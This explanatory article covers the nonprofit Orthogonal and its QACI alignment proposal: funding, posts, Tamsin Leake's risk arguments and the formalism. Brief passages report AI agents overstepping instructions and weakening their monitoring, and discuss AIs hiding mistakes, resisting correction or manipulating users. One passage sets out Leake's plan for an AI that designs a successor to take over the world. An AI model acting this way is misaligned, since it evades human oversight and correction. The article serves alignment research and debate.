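# Orthogonal and the QACI alignment proposal

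## Orthogonal's founding, people, money and output

Orthogonal is a small European nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research. Tamsin Leake announced it in 2023. Its main proposal is QACI, the question-answer counterfactual interval, which defines an AI's goal by what a person would have answered to a different question. Orthogonal hopes that even an AI far smarter than any human could pursue such a goal safely.

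The work belongs to the field of AI alignment, where researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users would want them to pursue. Developers today mostly train a model, look at how it behaves, and train it some more. This works tolerably as long as someone can notice and fix mistakes. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task, might hide its mistakes or resist correction. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has a reason to want the AI's goal to be right before running it.

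Agent foundations is the theoretical branch of alignment. Its researchers try to define goals, beliefs and decisions in terms meant to hold for AI systems of any strength, including ones nobody has built. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of who is working on what, describes the hoped-for sequence as a rigorous account of agents, then impossibility results and conditions that every aligned system must meet, and finally the design of safe architectures.

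Orthogonal is betting on a formal goal, which is a goal written entirely in mathematics, with no human words for the AI to interpret. One example is a formula that gives every available action a number. "Keep people happy" doesn't qualify, because the AI would have to decide what counts as "people" and "happy".

In a 2023 index of live alignment agendas, Gavin, who signs with a first name only, estimated that three people were working full-time on QACI, with a question mark after the number, compared with roughly 1,000 on nudging existing models by adjusting their outputs. The index lists QACI under "Galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions", alongside Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which had an estimated two people and attempts to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI.

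### The announcement

Leake announced Orthogonal on LessWrong, the forum where much of this research appears, shortly before 5 May 2023. On 5 May, Leake published *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* under the forum name carado and described the announcement as recent.

The short announcement described QACI as the "foremost agenda", and Leake expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment within short timelines (months to years)". Ambitious alignment here means alignment that still holds when the AI is superintelligent. The forecast is hard to score because "years" has no upper limit, though readers in 2023 would not have taken it to mean 2035. If money allowed, Leake also planned to hire theorists to work on related problems, such as finding "true names", which are mathematical definitions that capture a concept so exactly that they still hold when a powerful AI optimises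 for them.

Leake intended Orthogonal's work to complement other people's plans. Some researchers hoped to speed up alignment work by pairing humans with language models, an approach called cyborgism, and Leake wanted Orthogonal to do the research that such pairs would choose to accelerate. Other organisations might restrain their AI systems to gain time, which Orthogonal would use for its research. Leake also wanted to discuss research and strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American nonprofit most closely associated with agent foundations. The two largely shared a view of the risk, and Leake thought MIRI had the most experience of doing this research as an organisation rather than as scattered individuals.

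One commenter on Leake's post had at first dismissed Orthogonal, guessing that a group with MIRI's worldview would run into the same dead ends as MIRI. After reading the more important posts, the commenter still gave the group "a pretty low chance of making a difference", but thought enough of its ideas were unlike anyone else's to donate $15,000. Another commenter regretted that so few people had engaged with the agenda, and blamed the technical barrier to entry.

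The announcement also proposed a fellowship, in which people who had shown an interest in the research could work alongside the staff and find out whether the job suited them. Leake made it conditional on "adequate funding". Orthogonal did receive funding, but it is unclear whether the fellowship ever ran. The yearly reviews don't mention one. Gavin's entry on QACI for 2023 lists only Leake, and the entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) adds only Julia Persson.

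### People

Before Orthogonal, Leake was an independent researcher living on a grant. Leake is "founder" in the announcement but "co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal" on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work. Neither text names a second founder. Someone may have joined early enough to earn the title, or the wording may simply have changed. In the announcement, Leake also mentioned "several promising researchers" who intended to work full-time and several more who were considering it, but didn't name any of them.

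Persson is the only other researcher on record as working at Orthogonal. Leake and Persson together turned QACI into explicit mathematics. In the post presenting that work, carado thanks the pseudonymous mesaoptimizer for helping put the post together, but this is an editing credit and does not make mesaoptimizer a member of staff. The 2024 review gives only a range of one to ten people for QACI, so the two names are a better guide to how many worked on it.

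Nicholas Kross, an outside donor, wrote on Orthogonal's donation page that it was "the best AI alignment group active right now" and vouched for its members from personal experience. As a testimonial on a fundraising page, this is limited evidence of the team's quality.

### What Orthogonal keeps to itself

Leake promised "significant caution" about exfohazards, a coined term for information that is dangerous to spread, in this case anything that would help others build more powerful AI. Leake considered a policy document by Conjecture, a London AI company, a sensible precedent for handling such material internally. Posts for outside readers would be unlisted by default, so people could open them with the link but would not find them by browsing. On the donation page, Leake repeats the announcement nearly word for word but writes "locked posts" instead of unlisted ones, which sounds stricter.

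Leake's plan gives a reason for the caution. Half of the plan, as set out in May 2023, is to design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. A working design would serve a terrible goal as readily as a good one, so publishing it before the good goal exists would be reckless by Leake's own standards.

Leake argued in a forum comment that any such secrecy policy needs an escape clause: researchers should feel free to discuss a hazard unless they know about it only because other alignment researchers told them. A more precise version would limit how long the silence lasts. If somebody tells Leake about a hazard that Leake would have discovered alone a week later, that person may ask for only a week's silence. Leake was unsure how well people could apply this version in practice.

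Under the policy, outsiders cannot tell unlisted work from no work, so Orthogonal's public output is only a lower bound on what the group did.

### Money

The first grant came before Orthogonal was founded. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on humanity's long-run prospects, gave Leake $30,000 for six months of independent research on formal alignment and agent foundations. The fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists the grant in a table under February 2023, without giving reasons for it. The fund made the grant after raising its bar for funding at the end of 2022, and 28 per cent of its earlier grants from that year would not have met the new bar.

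Orthogonal's major funding came later in 2023 from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two grant programmes that ran at the same time with different advisers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed both programmes in a single table when it announced the round, and Orthogonal's row is easy to misread without the footnotes.

| Part of the award | Amount |
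|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants, first tranche | $438,000 |
| Lightspeed Grants, second tranche | $55,000 (the speculation grant replaced it) |
| Speculation grant | $275,000 |
| **Total meant for Orthogonal** | **$713,000** |

A speculation grant is money that a project receives before the fund has finished its round. According to the footnote that applies to Orthogonal, its speculation grant absorbed the second Lightspeed tranche, which leaves $438,000 plus $275,000. The formal recipient was Ashgro Inc, Orthogonal's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status of its own.

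Two of the yearly reviews list only part of this sum. Gavin gives "$438,000+", which is the first tranche. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives $55,000 for 2023 and 2024 combined, which matches the only part of the award that Orthogonal was not due to receive as a separate payment. That figure is about a thirteenth of the actual funding.

A sum of $713,000 is large for theoretical alignment research. Before the footnote's adjustment, Orthogonal's $493,000 was the largest Lightspeed sum in the table. The 2024 review lists $123,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda over the same two years, but $1.7 million for the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, a better-known nonprofit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set its own amounts after Lightspeed's to avoid over-funding groups that had applied to both, so the fact that its process added nothing for Orthogonal at the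 end of the round is only weak evidence of a low opinion of the group.

Leake's earlier stipend worked out to $5,000 a month. At that rate, three people would cost $180,000 a year, and $713,000 would pay them for almost four years, before the sponsor's fee and other expenses. Actual salaries may well have been higher. Still, given these figures, a shortage of money is not the obvious explanation for how little Orthogonal has made public since 2024.

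Much less information is available about later grants. The 2024 review lists no funding beyond the 2023 round, and Arb Research stopped collating funding figures for the 2025 edition.

### Output and present status

The public output consists of forum posts. In order, with dates where they are known:

- **Spring 2023:** the founding announcement.
- **5 May 2023:** *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, which divides the plan into building a formal goal and designing an AI that pursues it.
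- **After May 2023:** Leake and Persson's formalisation of QACI, the central technical document.
- **Later, undated:** a post in which Leake argues that almost everything about the future depends on which of two engineering problems people solve, and hardly at all on politics or economics.
- **Later, undated:** a post on two heads of rival AI companies, each racing to build a superintelligence that would satisfy its builder's own values.
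- **2024:** *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, on how an AI should weigh hypotheses about the world before it has evidence, and how that weighting could turn against its users.

The first three posts set out most of the organisation's programme, and two of them are statements of intent. Leake had been writing about these ideas before Orthogonal existed, and one commenter under the announcement said the earlier posts were enough evidence that the work deserved funding. The list therefore understates Leake's output, and it may omit more work because of the policy on unlisted posts.

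The record of Orthogonal's work stops after 2024. The QACI entry in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists only the 2024 post as output for that year. In the next edition, which covers December 2024 to November 2025, Arb Research have no entry for QACI in their chapter on theory, although the chapter's section on agent foundations lists ten outputs by other people. Orthogonal is also absent from the reviewers' list of organisations that were active but had published nothing, and from their "graveyard" of agendas they knew to be dead.

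That absence is weak evidence. Arb Research warn against inferring much about relevance from the omission of a paper or researcher, and they spent only about two hours on each entry. Such a survey is also likely to miss a group that publishes in unlisted posts. The donation page does not show whether Orthogonal is still active either. It lists Ashgro as the host and orxl.org as the website, but it is undated and its text is almost unchanged from the 2023 announcement. The last dated sign of work from Orthogonal is the 2024 post on priors, and it is unclear whether the organisation is still active at the end of 2026.

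## Tamsin Leake's view of AI risk and the case for a formal goal

Leake set out the reasoning behind Orthogonal's plan in May 2023, in the theory-of-change post that appeared under the name carado. It turns on the idea of a strong agent with a coherent goal, which is an AI that steers the world effectively towards a single goal. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The first strong agent with a coherent goal will determine what happens to the world.
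2. Ordinary progress on current AI will lead to such an agent, by a route that doesn't let anybody choose its goal.
3. Good goals are a very narrow target, so a goal that nobody chose will almost certainly lead to human extinction.
4. People therefore need to design two things first: a goal that would be good to pursue, and an AI that takes a goal as input and pursues it.

Leake did not think the AI systems of 2023 were agents of this sort, and saw little hope in making them safe after they were built: "You do not align AI; you build aligned AI." Leake argued that if such a system were powerful enough to save the world once aligned, it would kill everyone before anyone managed to align it. This leaves little room for a stage in which AI is powerful enough to be a great help but not yet dangerous. Much of the disagreement with Leake is about whether this stage exists.

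Leake reached the plan by "backchaining", which means starting from an at least remotely plausible story in which the world survives and working backwards to what somebody has to do now. Leake wanted to avoid spending years on questions that turn out not to matter, and gave as examples "what is the shape of human values?" and "what does GPT4 want?" One commenter thought these were exactly the questions to ask, since the whole danger comes from minds that want things. Backchaining also makes the work depend heavily on the story. In Leake's story, the world needs both a correct formal goal and a kind of AI that nobody has built, so a group could finish half the plan and still have nothing to use.

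### Why the goal has to be mathematics

Leake worries that if developers build an AI's goal around the part of a neural network that represents people, the goal could lose its meaning, because the AI's concepts may change as it learns. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and a goal of conserving phlogiston would have meant nothing once chemists dropped the idea. In Leake's view, the same could happen to "people" or "happiness" in an AI that comes to know far more than humans do, or that designs a successor with a very different internal structure.

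Vagueness is dangerous even if the concepts don't change. Leake wrote in a later comment that informal definitions leave room for interpretation, which a superintelligence could use to pick whichever values make its job easiest. Leake knew of nothing except fully formal definitions that would keep their meaning whatever kind of AI looked at them.

Leake wanted the goal to be "eventually aligned", meaning aligned from a certain point onwards rather than up to a certain point. Many safety methods work on weak systems but may fail on strong ones. With an eventually aligned goal, a weak AI might badly misjudge what the formula implies, but a stronger one would judge better, and further gains in intelligence would only help. However, the developers have to be sure their AI is past that point when they launch it.

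Leake's test for such a goal uses a computationally unbounded mathematical oracle, an imaginary device that can answer any mathematical question, however long the calculation. The oracle calculates which action best satisfies the goal, and the goal passes if that action is desirable. What remains is to design a real AI, with limited computing power, that approximates the oracle closely enough. The test is useful because it separates flaws in the goal from flaws in an AI's attempt to pursue it. But nobody can run the test, so people can only argue that a goal would pass. Passing also doesn't establish how close the approximation must be, since an AI searching through vast numbers of actions may choose one whose score it has greatly overestimated.

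### Odds, governance and other people's research

Leake never presented the plan as likely to work. In May 2023, Leake estimated that it would not save more than half of possible worlds (ways that history might go), "or maybe even >10%", and claimed only that it would account for most of the worlds that anyone saves. In an undated comment, Leake defended working on the hard version of the problem, arguing that people will need such a plan if alignment is hard, which Leake still thought very likely.

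In the same post, Leake strongly favoured governance but expected it to buy "a few years at most", and feared that talk of AI risk would draw more people, and even governments, into the race. Leake later raised the same concern about warning shots, meaning AI incidents alarming enough to change minds, because some onlookers might conclude that AI is powerful and that they should build one. There is also some evidence of people responding to growing AI power by asking for restraint. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that about 1,337 employees, including senior people from all the major Western labs, have asked the US government to help pace AI progress, although their request is not a policy.

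Leake also thought that most attempts to control what goes on inside current AI systems were the wrong approach, and "net harmful when published". The May 2023 post gives little support for this. Leake argued more fully in the undated comments that insights about AI help the people building dangerous systems more than they help the people trying to prevent disaster, but gave no figures. Leake applied this argument to widely available chatbots and even to tools for cyborgism, which Orthogonal had hoped would speed up research like its own. The argument is also consistent with Orthogonal's habit of leaving posts unlisted.

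Leake advised giving money to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, rather than investing it in the chipmaker Nvidia. Leake thought this held even for entirely selfish people, since they also want to survive, and for people who planned to donate their Nvidia profits later. Leake conceded that $10 million sounded like a lot for such groups, and that this was not a very informed opinion.

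### Two posts on the race

Leake returned to the politics of AI in two posts that probably date from late 2023. *We're all in this together* argues that nearly everything about the future depends on which engineering problem people solve first: how to build a superintelligent AI, in which case everyone dies, or how to build an aligned one, in which case everyone gets utopia. Leake thinks the heads of AI companies are making the first outcome more likely by mistake. Since they would die too, Leake sees the task as explaining this to them rather than defeating them. In Leake's view, who launches the aligned AI affects only the details of the utopia. Leake put the time left at "0 to 5 years", which runs to around the end of 2028.

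In the comments on *We're all in this together*, Thane Ruthenis agreed that nobody in charge wants extinction but did not trust their utopias. An aligned AI does what its designers intend, and Ruthenis thought most people's utopias would be "death or a hellscape" for most others. Ruthenis preferred an international ban and slower routes to greater intelligence, such as enhancing human brains. Leake's best answer is a suggestion in the undated comments to build the goal around one person, or a small group, who wants everybody's values satisfied. This shows how a good outcome could come about, but Ruthenis was worried about who would actually be in charge.

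The other post, *How LDT helps reduce the AI arms race*, concerns Alice and Bob, two company heads racing to build a superintelligence that would fill the universe with whatever its owner values. Each would rather slow down, but fears that the other would then win. Leake's solution draws on logical decision theory (LDT), under which an agent chooses as if its decision also sets the result wherever the same reasoning is run, including in other agents' predictions of it. Leake argues that Alice and Bob should both slow down, and that the winner should tell the superintelligence to serve a mixture of both sets of values. The loser's share depends on how likely they were to win and how likely they were to have kept the same bargain if they had. Bob can't fake his willingness to keep it, because Alice's superintelligence would detect the deception.

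Whether Bob should accept the bargain depends on how much Bob values half a universe compared with a whole one. In a made-up example, if Alice and Bob both slow down, each has a 40 per cent chance of launching an aligned superintelligence, and there is a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies. If Bob alone races, Bob's chance rises to 50 per cent, Alice's falls to 10 per cent and the chance that everyone dies doubles to 40 per cent. Racing and keeping everything gives Bob a whole universe in 50 per cent of cases, while cooperating gives Bob half a universe in 80 per cent of cases. If half a universe is worth half as much to Bob as a whole one, racing is worth 0.5 and cooperating 0.4, so Bob should race. If it is worth 90 per cent as much, cooperating is worth 0.72, so Bob should slow down. The bargain therefore works best for people who agree with Leake that the details of utopia hardly matter.

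Leake admitted that the argument fails if Alice is certain that her AI will be aligned however fast she goes. Commenters pointed out that Bob will also race if he starts out expecting Alice to give him nothing for slowing down. They also noted that company heads tend to have long experience of deception, so a clever argument for trusting a rival may only make them suspicious. One commenter liked the idea but doubted that it could spread in five years. Leake hoped that persuading just the current heads of the major labs would gain most of the time that such an approach could gain.

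Leake seems to have become more supportive of slowing AI down. The May 2023 post treats governance as a side issue, while in the later post Leake says that outsiders have much to gain from forcing both companies to slow down, for instance through regulation. This need not be a reversal, since a few extra years matter a lot to someone who expects superintelligence within five years.

### Objections to a formal goal

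Several commenters on the theory-of-change post doubted that morality could be expressed in mathematics. One pointed out that no equation exists for how a robot should rescue someone from a burning house. Another said they judged moral questions by a fuzzy recognition of features, which they expected no formula to capture. They asked why a formula that couldn't guide their own decisions would work for an AI.

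This would be close to decisive if Leake were trying to write morality down, but the plan is to describe a person who already has it. A member of Orthogonal explained in a comment on the post that the formal target is a piece of data with a causal link to a human, who then supplies the values. Leake thought an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) would probably be enough to describe a channel of communication with a human on Earth. The human could then ask for an assistant that finds out what people want. The hard part becomes identifying the right data and the right person mathematically, which is at least a different problem from formalising ethics.

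Another commenter wanted to see the ideas work on something easier first, such as an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible. Orthogonal replied that diamonds are harder, because the definition of a diamond would have to survive any change in the AI's model of physics, whereas a string of data is pure information. Orthogonal also hoped that weaker systems might return readable advice on how to get through the dangerous period. This hope is hard to reconcile with an eventually aligned goal, because there is no particular reason to trust advice from a system below the threshold.

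Another commenter was "not at all convinced" that capable systems would be strong agents with coherent goals, and thought Leake had done too little to justify the assumption. People are the obvious counterexample, since they plan when they have to but get through most of life on habits and learned reactions. Leake's best reply is that a single strong agent would be enough to cause disaster. Even if AI tools stay controllable, somebody can use them to build an AI that is not a tool, and Leake thought a harmless superhuman assistant was "one query away from outputting world-ending code". The argument therefore requires only that strong agents be possible and tempting to build, not that they be the natural form of intelligence. But it doesn't show that such an agent would beat many capable systems of other kinds.

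The most thorough critic in the comments rejected the idea of a finished goal, arguing that alignment needs continuous upkeep because humans and AIs will both keep changing their picture of the world. The critic added that even mathematics can't provide a fixed basis, since philosophers still disagree about its foundations. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a formal goal can state its axioms. Philosophers disagree about which axioms to accept, but they mostly agree on what follows from a given set. The goal's meaning is more likely to drift where the formula has to connect with the physical world.

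Leake's answer to the demand for upkeep comes from a separate discussion, where Leake describes an AI that takes a single action without interacting with the world beforehand. That action would probably be to design a second AI, robust enough to keep itself aligned and to take over the world before rivals could put pressure on it. The second AI would therefore handle the upkeep. In another comment, carado adds that people's views on how to organise society should change but their deepest values should not, and that the goal has to capture only those values. This position is coherent, but it depends entirely on the first AI being aligned. If that AI is slightly misaligned, its successor will preserve the error.

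### The premise about current AI, three years on

As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers have also caught some agents overstepping their instructions or weakening the monitoring on them. These agents are very different from the systems that Leake described in 2023 as barely having goals. But an agent that misbehaves to finish a task may have no goal beyond finishing it. Leake's term requires a single goal that governs everything the system does and the power to steer the world towards that goal. The known misbehaviour doesn't show that any agent has either.

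Developers keep finding behaviour they didn't ask for, which gives some support to the premise that ordinary progress produces agents whose goals nobody quite chose. The evidence fits less well with the sudden change Leake expected, in which powerful optimisers "won't sit around long enough for us to look at them". So far agents have become more capable over several years, and researchers have had plenty of time to study them. Leake could answer that no agent has crossed the threshold yet, but then the prediction is very hard to check before it is too late.

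In 2023 Leake argued that we see no strong agents because, in worlds where somebody built one, people are dead and can't remark on it. A commenter objected that nobody can verify a claim about other worlds. In a later comment, Leake, posting as carado, took the more moderate view that being alive is some evidence about the danger, though less than it would be if people could survive an AI takeover and observe it.

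### Using AI to do the theory

Leake did think current AI could serve as a component in designing the safe system, and that Orthogonal might eventually ask the large AI companies to merge with it and help. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, is now pursuing a similar idea on a much larger scale. Its founders come from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and $100–150 million to begin with, at least 140 times Orthogonal's known award from 2023.

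Their case rests on two developments. Coding agents have improved so quickly since late 2025 that AI can now run experiments, and frontier models have begun to settle open problems in mathematics. The founders cite the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and the evidence from mathematics has become much stronger since they wrote. They think theory makes automation safer, because a proof and an experiment can each expose false progress that the other would miss. They acknowledge that all their bets could fail, and that AI may become misaligned before it has done enough of the work. Resolution is betting that the middle stage exists and lasts long enough for AI to do that work.

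Resolution is not taking up Leake's programme. Agent foundations is only one of six areas in its initial portfolio, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, an interview with one of Resolution's founders. A useful result might only show that one family of algorithms works where another fails. Much of this work would help companies train neural networks more safely, an approach Leake considered fraught from the start.

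Automation may also help least with choosing definitions, which is where Orthogonal most needs help. Resolution's founders suggest that this may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they say models still lack the judgement of the best human researchers. A formal goal consists almost entirely of definitions. A computer can check that a theorem follows from a definition of "what this person would have answered", but not that the definition means what its author intended. Experiments on current AI are a poor way to check this if, as Leake believes, current AI behaves nothing like a superintelligence. When someone proposed using current models to help formalise QACI, Leake thought it might work but suggested trying by hand first, because "it feels like we've barely tried".

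## How QACI turns one question and answer into a goal

In QACI (pronounced "quashy"), a person receives a question file, works for about a week and saves an answer file. The real question file contains only random bits. The AI's goal is defined by the answer the person would have saved if the file had instead held a readable question of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

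Hardly anything else in the universe will match a file of random bits that long, so a formula can use the file to pick out one computer at one moment, and through it the person at the keyboard. If the AI asked the person what to do, it would have a motive to manipulate them into whatever answer made its job easiest. In QACI the week comes before the AI's launch. The AI can guess the answer but can't change it, because the answer is a fixed fact about what would have happened.

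### From PreDCA to the formal version

Leake started from PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), Vanessa Kosoy's alignment proposal. It depends critically on the theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which describes the whole world from outside, with the AI as one part of it. Under PreDCA, the AI searches that world for agents that could have prevented the AI from existing, narrows them down to its human user, infers what the user values, and helps. It infers values from behaviour, treating a set of preferences as a good fit for an agent if the preferences are simple and the agent satisfies them much better than random behaviour would.

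QACI keeps two features of PreDCA, the view from outside and a user fixed at a moment before the launch, whose values the AI cannot influence. The rest of PreDCA looked risky. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake has Ritsuko, a scientist from an anime series, worry that the search might settle on a nearby fly, or on evolution, instead of the user. QACI looks for a string of bits, which is easier to identify than an agent. A person can also write down what they want, so the AI doesn't have to infer it.

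In the earliest version of QACI, the AI made the random file itself, the user thought about it for a day, and the AI did nothing until an answer came back. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* was the first attempt at the mathematics. It used "carver" functions to split a world into the file and everything else, and used both the real question and the real answer to find the right location. The hypothetical person scored the AI's actions one at a time, and the scores were clamped so that an enormous score from a mistaken location couldn't outweigh the rest.

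*QACI the problem of blob location* recast the search as a list of weighted guesses about where the file is, such as a 40 per cent chance of one location and a 25 per cent chance of another. Each guess came with its own method for swapping the file. The paper also required the question to come before the answer, and the answer before the AI. In Leake's later story about the plan, the random file had grown to a gigabyte and the person could reply with a formula that called for further weeks of thought.

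In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson drop the real answer and search for an answer only in the hypothetical week. They also ask the person for a single function that scores every action, so they no longer have to ask about each action separately.

### Fixing the files and weighting the universes

The procedure begins with three long strings of bits: the question blob q and two observation blobs, μ₁ and μ₂. The developers make μ₁ before q, and μ₂ after q but before they launch the AI. Leake and Persson would probably fill the observations with the AI's code, a full explanation of QACI, a copy of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, and a language model. μ₂ would mostly repeat μ₁, with newer content added. The observations help single out our world, since a universe that contained q by chance would be unlikely to also contain matching copies of Wikipedia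 before and after it.

The formula then ranges over every universe that a computer could run. Here α is a universe's starting state and laws, and ω is a snapshot of the universe at some moment. Each α has a weight P(α), which shrinks as the description of α gets longer. In Leake and Persson's tentative version, α is the starting tape of a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any quantum program. If the tape contains the binary number N, its weight is proportional to 1/(N + 1)², so each extra bit divides the weight by roughly four.

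Weight also falls with time. A snapshot n steps into a universe has a weight proportional to 1/(n + 1)². At step 1,000 that is about a millionth, whereas halving the weight at every step would leave about 10⁻³⁰¹. The slower decline matters because people appear very late in the history of the universe. For a similar reason, the machine has to be a quantum computer, because an ordinary one might need exponentially many steps to reach a world like ours.

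### Finding the blobs

The formula considers every way of reading a file out of a snapshot and gives more weight to the simpler and faster ones, so nobody has to tell the AI how a hard drive's elementary particles encode a file.

Each guess about a blob's location uses two programs. The first, f, splits a snapshot ω into the blob b and τ (tau), which is everything else. The second, g, builds a snapshot from τ and any blob of the same length. In a toy universe made of the eight bits 01101001, f might read off the third to fifth bits, 101, and leave 01001 as τ. If g receives this τ and the blob 000, it returns 01000001. Applying f to this new universe must give 000 and the same τ, and this must hold for every possible replacement blob. A program that carries a copy of the original blob and returns it whatever the world is like fails this check.

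Leake and Persson write γ (gamma) for the resulting recipe. With b′ as the replacement, γ(b′) is the altered world and γ(b) the original one. In slightly simplified notation:

weight of γ = sum over f, g and ω of K(f, g | ξ) × D(ω) × average over b′ of S(ω, γ(b′)) / T(b′)

- **K(f, g | ξ)** is the simplicity weight of the two programs together, so information that both use counts against them only once.
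- **ξ** (xi) is background information that all the searches share, such as how to read a certain laptop's memory out of the physics. Given ξ, a search needs only a date and a memory range, and the formula is more likely to find the question and the answer in the same way.
- **D(ω)** is the weight of the snapshot within the period that the search covers.
- **S(ω, γ(b′))** measures how much of their past the original and altered worlds have in common. Without it, g could respond to a change in one file by producing a completely different planet.
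- **T(b′)** is the time that g and f take to run with b′.

For each pair of programs, the formula keeps only the snapshots with the highest D, which should be the earliest ones in which the programs work. This is meant to favour the real file over later copies. The formula also searches for q and μ₂ only in the future of the world that contains μ₁. Finally, the world with q must lead to the world with μ₂ more than the other way round, a condition that Ritsuko calls "a bit hacky".

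### Changing the question and finding the answer

Once the formula has a location γ for the question q, it can easily replace q with another question, q′. This might be "return a good scoring of actions" padded with zeros to the length of q, and γ(q′) is the world in which the person opens that file. If a quantum process generated q, such a world may already exist, because on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics every possible outcome happens in some branch. *QACI the problem of blob location* suggests that changing the question may simply mean finding the branch where the random bits came out differently.

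The answer is harder to find because nobody knows what it will be. A short string such as "yes" turns up by chance all over the universe, so an open search would return whatever was easiest to find. One reader of the formalisation could see no purpose in its cryptography, but it exists to solve this problem. The person signs the answer π (here a string of bits, not the number) together with the question:

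Sign(π, q′) = H(π followed by q′), followed by π

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that nobody can realistically guess without computing it. Leake and Persson set the length at 2³¹ bits, or about 268 megabytes. The signed answer must be as long as q, so a one-gigabyte question would leave about 732 megabytes for the answer itself.

Leake and Persson require that people be able to compute H but that the AI be unable to, even with superhumanly clever tricks. H must also take longer to compute than the correct f and g have time to run, or these programs could produce signed answers themselves instead of finding them in the world. One suggestion is a hash that requires a quantum computer, paired with an AI that runs only on ordinary computers. Leake and Persson don't supply a function that meets these requirements.

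The signature also compensates for a loose definition of the future. In the tentative physics, a snapshot counts as later than γ(q′) if it occurs after it in the same universe, whether or not one led to the other. The search could therefore include branches where the person never saw q′, but people there would have no reason to sign an answer to it. The formula sets no deadline, so it relies on the person keeping to the agreed week and on the preference for the nearest matching moment.

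The result, QACI(q′), is a weighted list of possible answers. Each answer's weight is the total weight of the places where the formula finds it with a valid signature.

### From an answer to an action

The formula next evaluates each answer as an expression in a formal mathematical language that the developers chose beforehand. It discards any answer that isn't a valid expression of the right type, so ordinary prose has no effect. A valid answer is a function that takes q, μ₁, μ₂, α, γ and ξ as inputs and returns an action-scoring function u. For each action a available to the AI, u(a) is a number from 0 to 1. An action is also a string of bits, such as a Linux command.

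Now let h stand for one complete hypothesis, consisting of a universe α, background information ξ, and locations for μ₁, μ₂ and q. Its weight W(h) is the product of the weights of those five parts. The final score of an action is:

Score(a) = sum over h of W(h) × sum over u of p(u | h) × u(a)

Here p(u | h) is the share of the valid answers under h, by weight, that produce u. These shares add up to 1, so a hypothesis doesn't lose influence when its answer is hard to find. Leake and Persson want the weights to depend on how well a hypothesis locates the observations and the question. They are less sure about taking an average. As an alternative, they suggest Rose, a bargaining rule by the pseudonymous Diffractor that would make threats between scoring functions less effective.

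Leaving out the time penalties, suppose there are only two hypotheses about where the question is. The true location takes 20 bits to describe and a false copy takes 23. If each extra bit halves the weight, the true location has eight times the weight of the copy, so it gets 8/9 of the total and the copy gets 1/9.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Score for action A | Score for action B |
|---|---|---|---|
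| True location | 8/9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| False copy | 1/9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.81** | **0.29** |

The AI chooses A, even though the false copy gives B a perfect score. Leake and Persson suggest a steeper simplicity weight, which squares the penalty. A three-bit difference then produces a weight ratio of 64 to 1, and the totals become 0.89 for A and 0.21 for B. With these scores, B wins only if the false copy has more than about 44 per cent of the weight.

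No computer could evaluate the full formula, which runs through every computable universe from the beginning, so the AI has to guess which action would score highest. Leake defends this by comparing it to guessing whether a certain boy in the room is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. A full calculation would have to start at the Big Bang, but anyone who knows the boy can make a decent guess. *The formal goal is a pointer* extends the argument to values, claiming that the goal only has to point at them and that a sufficiently advanced AI will learn what people value anyway, as part of learning about the world.

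This is a good reply to the complaint that nobody can compute the formula, but it doesn't establish how accurate the AI's guesses have to be.

### Queries that call further queries

The person doesn't have to finish devising a goal for a superintelligence in one week. The answer can be any mathematical expression of the right type, including one that calls QACI again with the person's notes as the new question. The formula then refers to another version of the same week, in which the same person opens the file and finds the notes. The person doesn't remember the earlier week, but can improve the notes and pass them on. Each version of the person lives through only one week, but a chain of 1,000 queries amounts to about 19 years of work, and a chain of 52,000 to about a thousand years.

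The person's answer receives α, γ and ξ as inputs so that these further queries can reuse the location the formula has already found. If each query had to locate the question again, errors would build up.

A single chain would be fragile because the person might be hit by a truck during one of the weeks. Leake therefore proposes large networks of queries, in which many versions of the person could work on the same notes, and later versions could compare the results and ignore any that came back empty or garbled. The person also gains something close to a mathematical oracle. They can use an answer to request a new query whose file contains the notes and the result of some calculation, however long the calculation would take. The next version reads the result, although the AI still has to guess what that result would be.

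Anyone who opens the file and finds English will realise they are in a hypothetical week. The scheme needs someone who can stay calm about this and keep working. Ritsuko, a fictional character, claims to be such a person.

Leake regards QACI as an implementation of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Leake's index of posts, *the QACI alignment plan*, groups CEV with the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity would work out what is good before doing anything irreversible. In QACI the reflection happens only in the hypothetical weeks, so the world doesn't have to wait for it.

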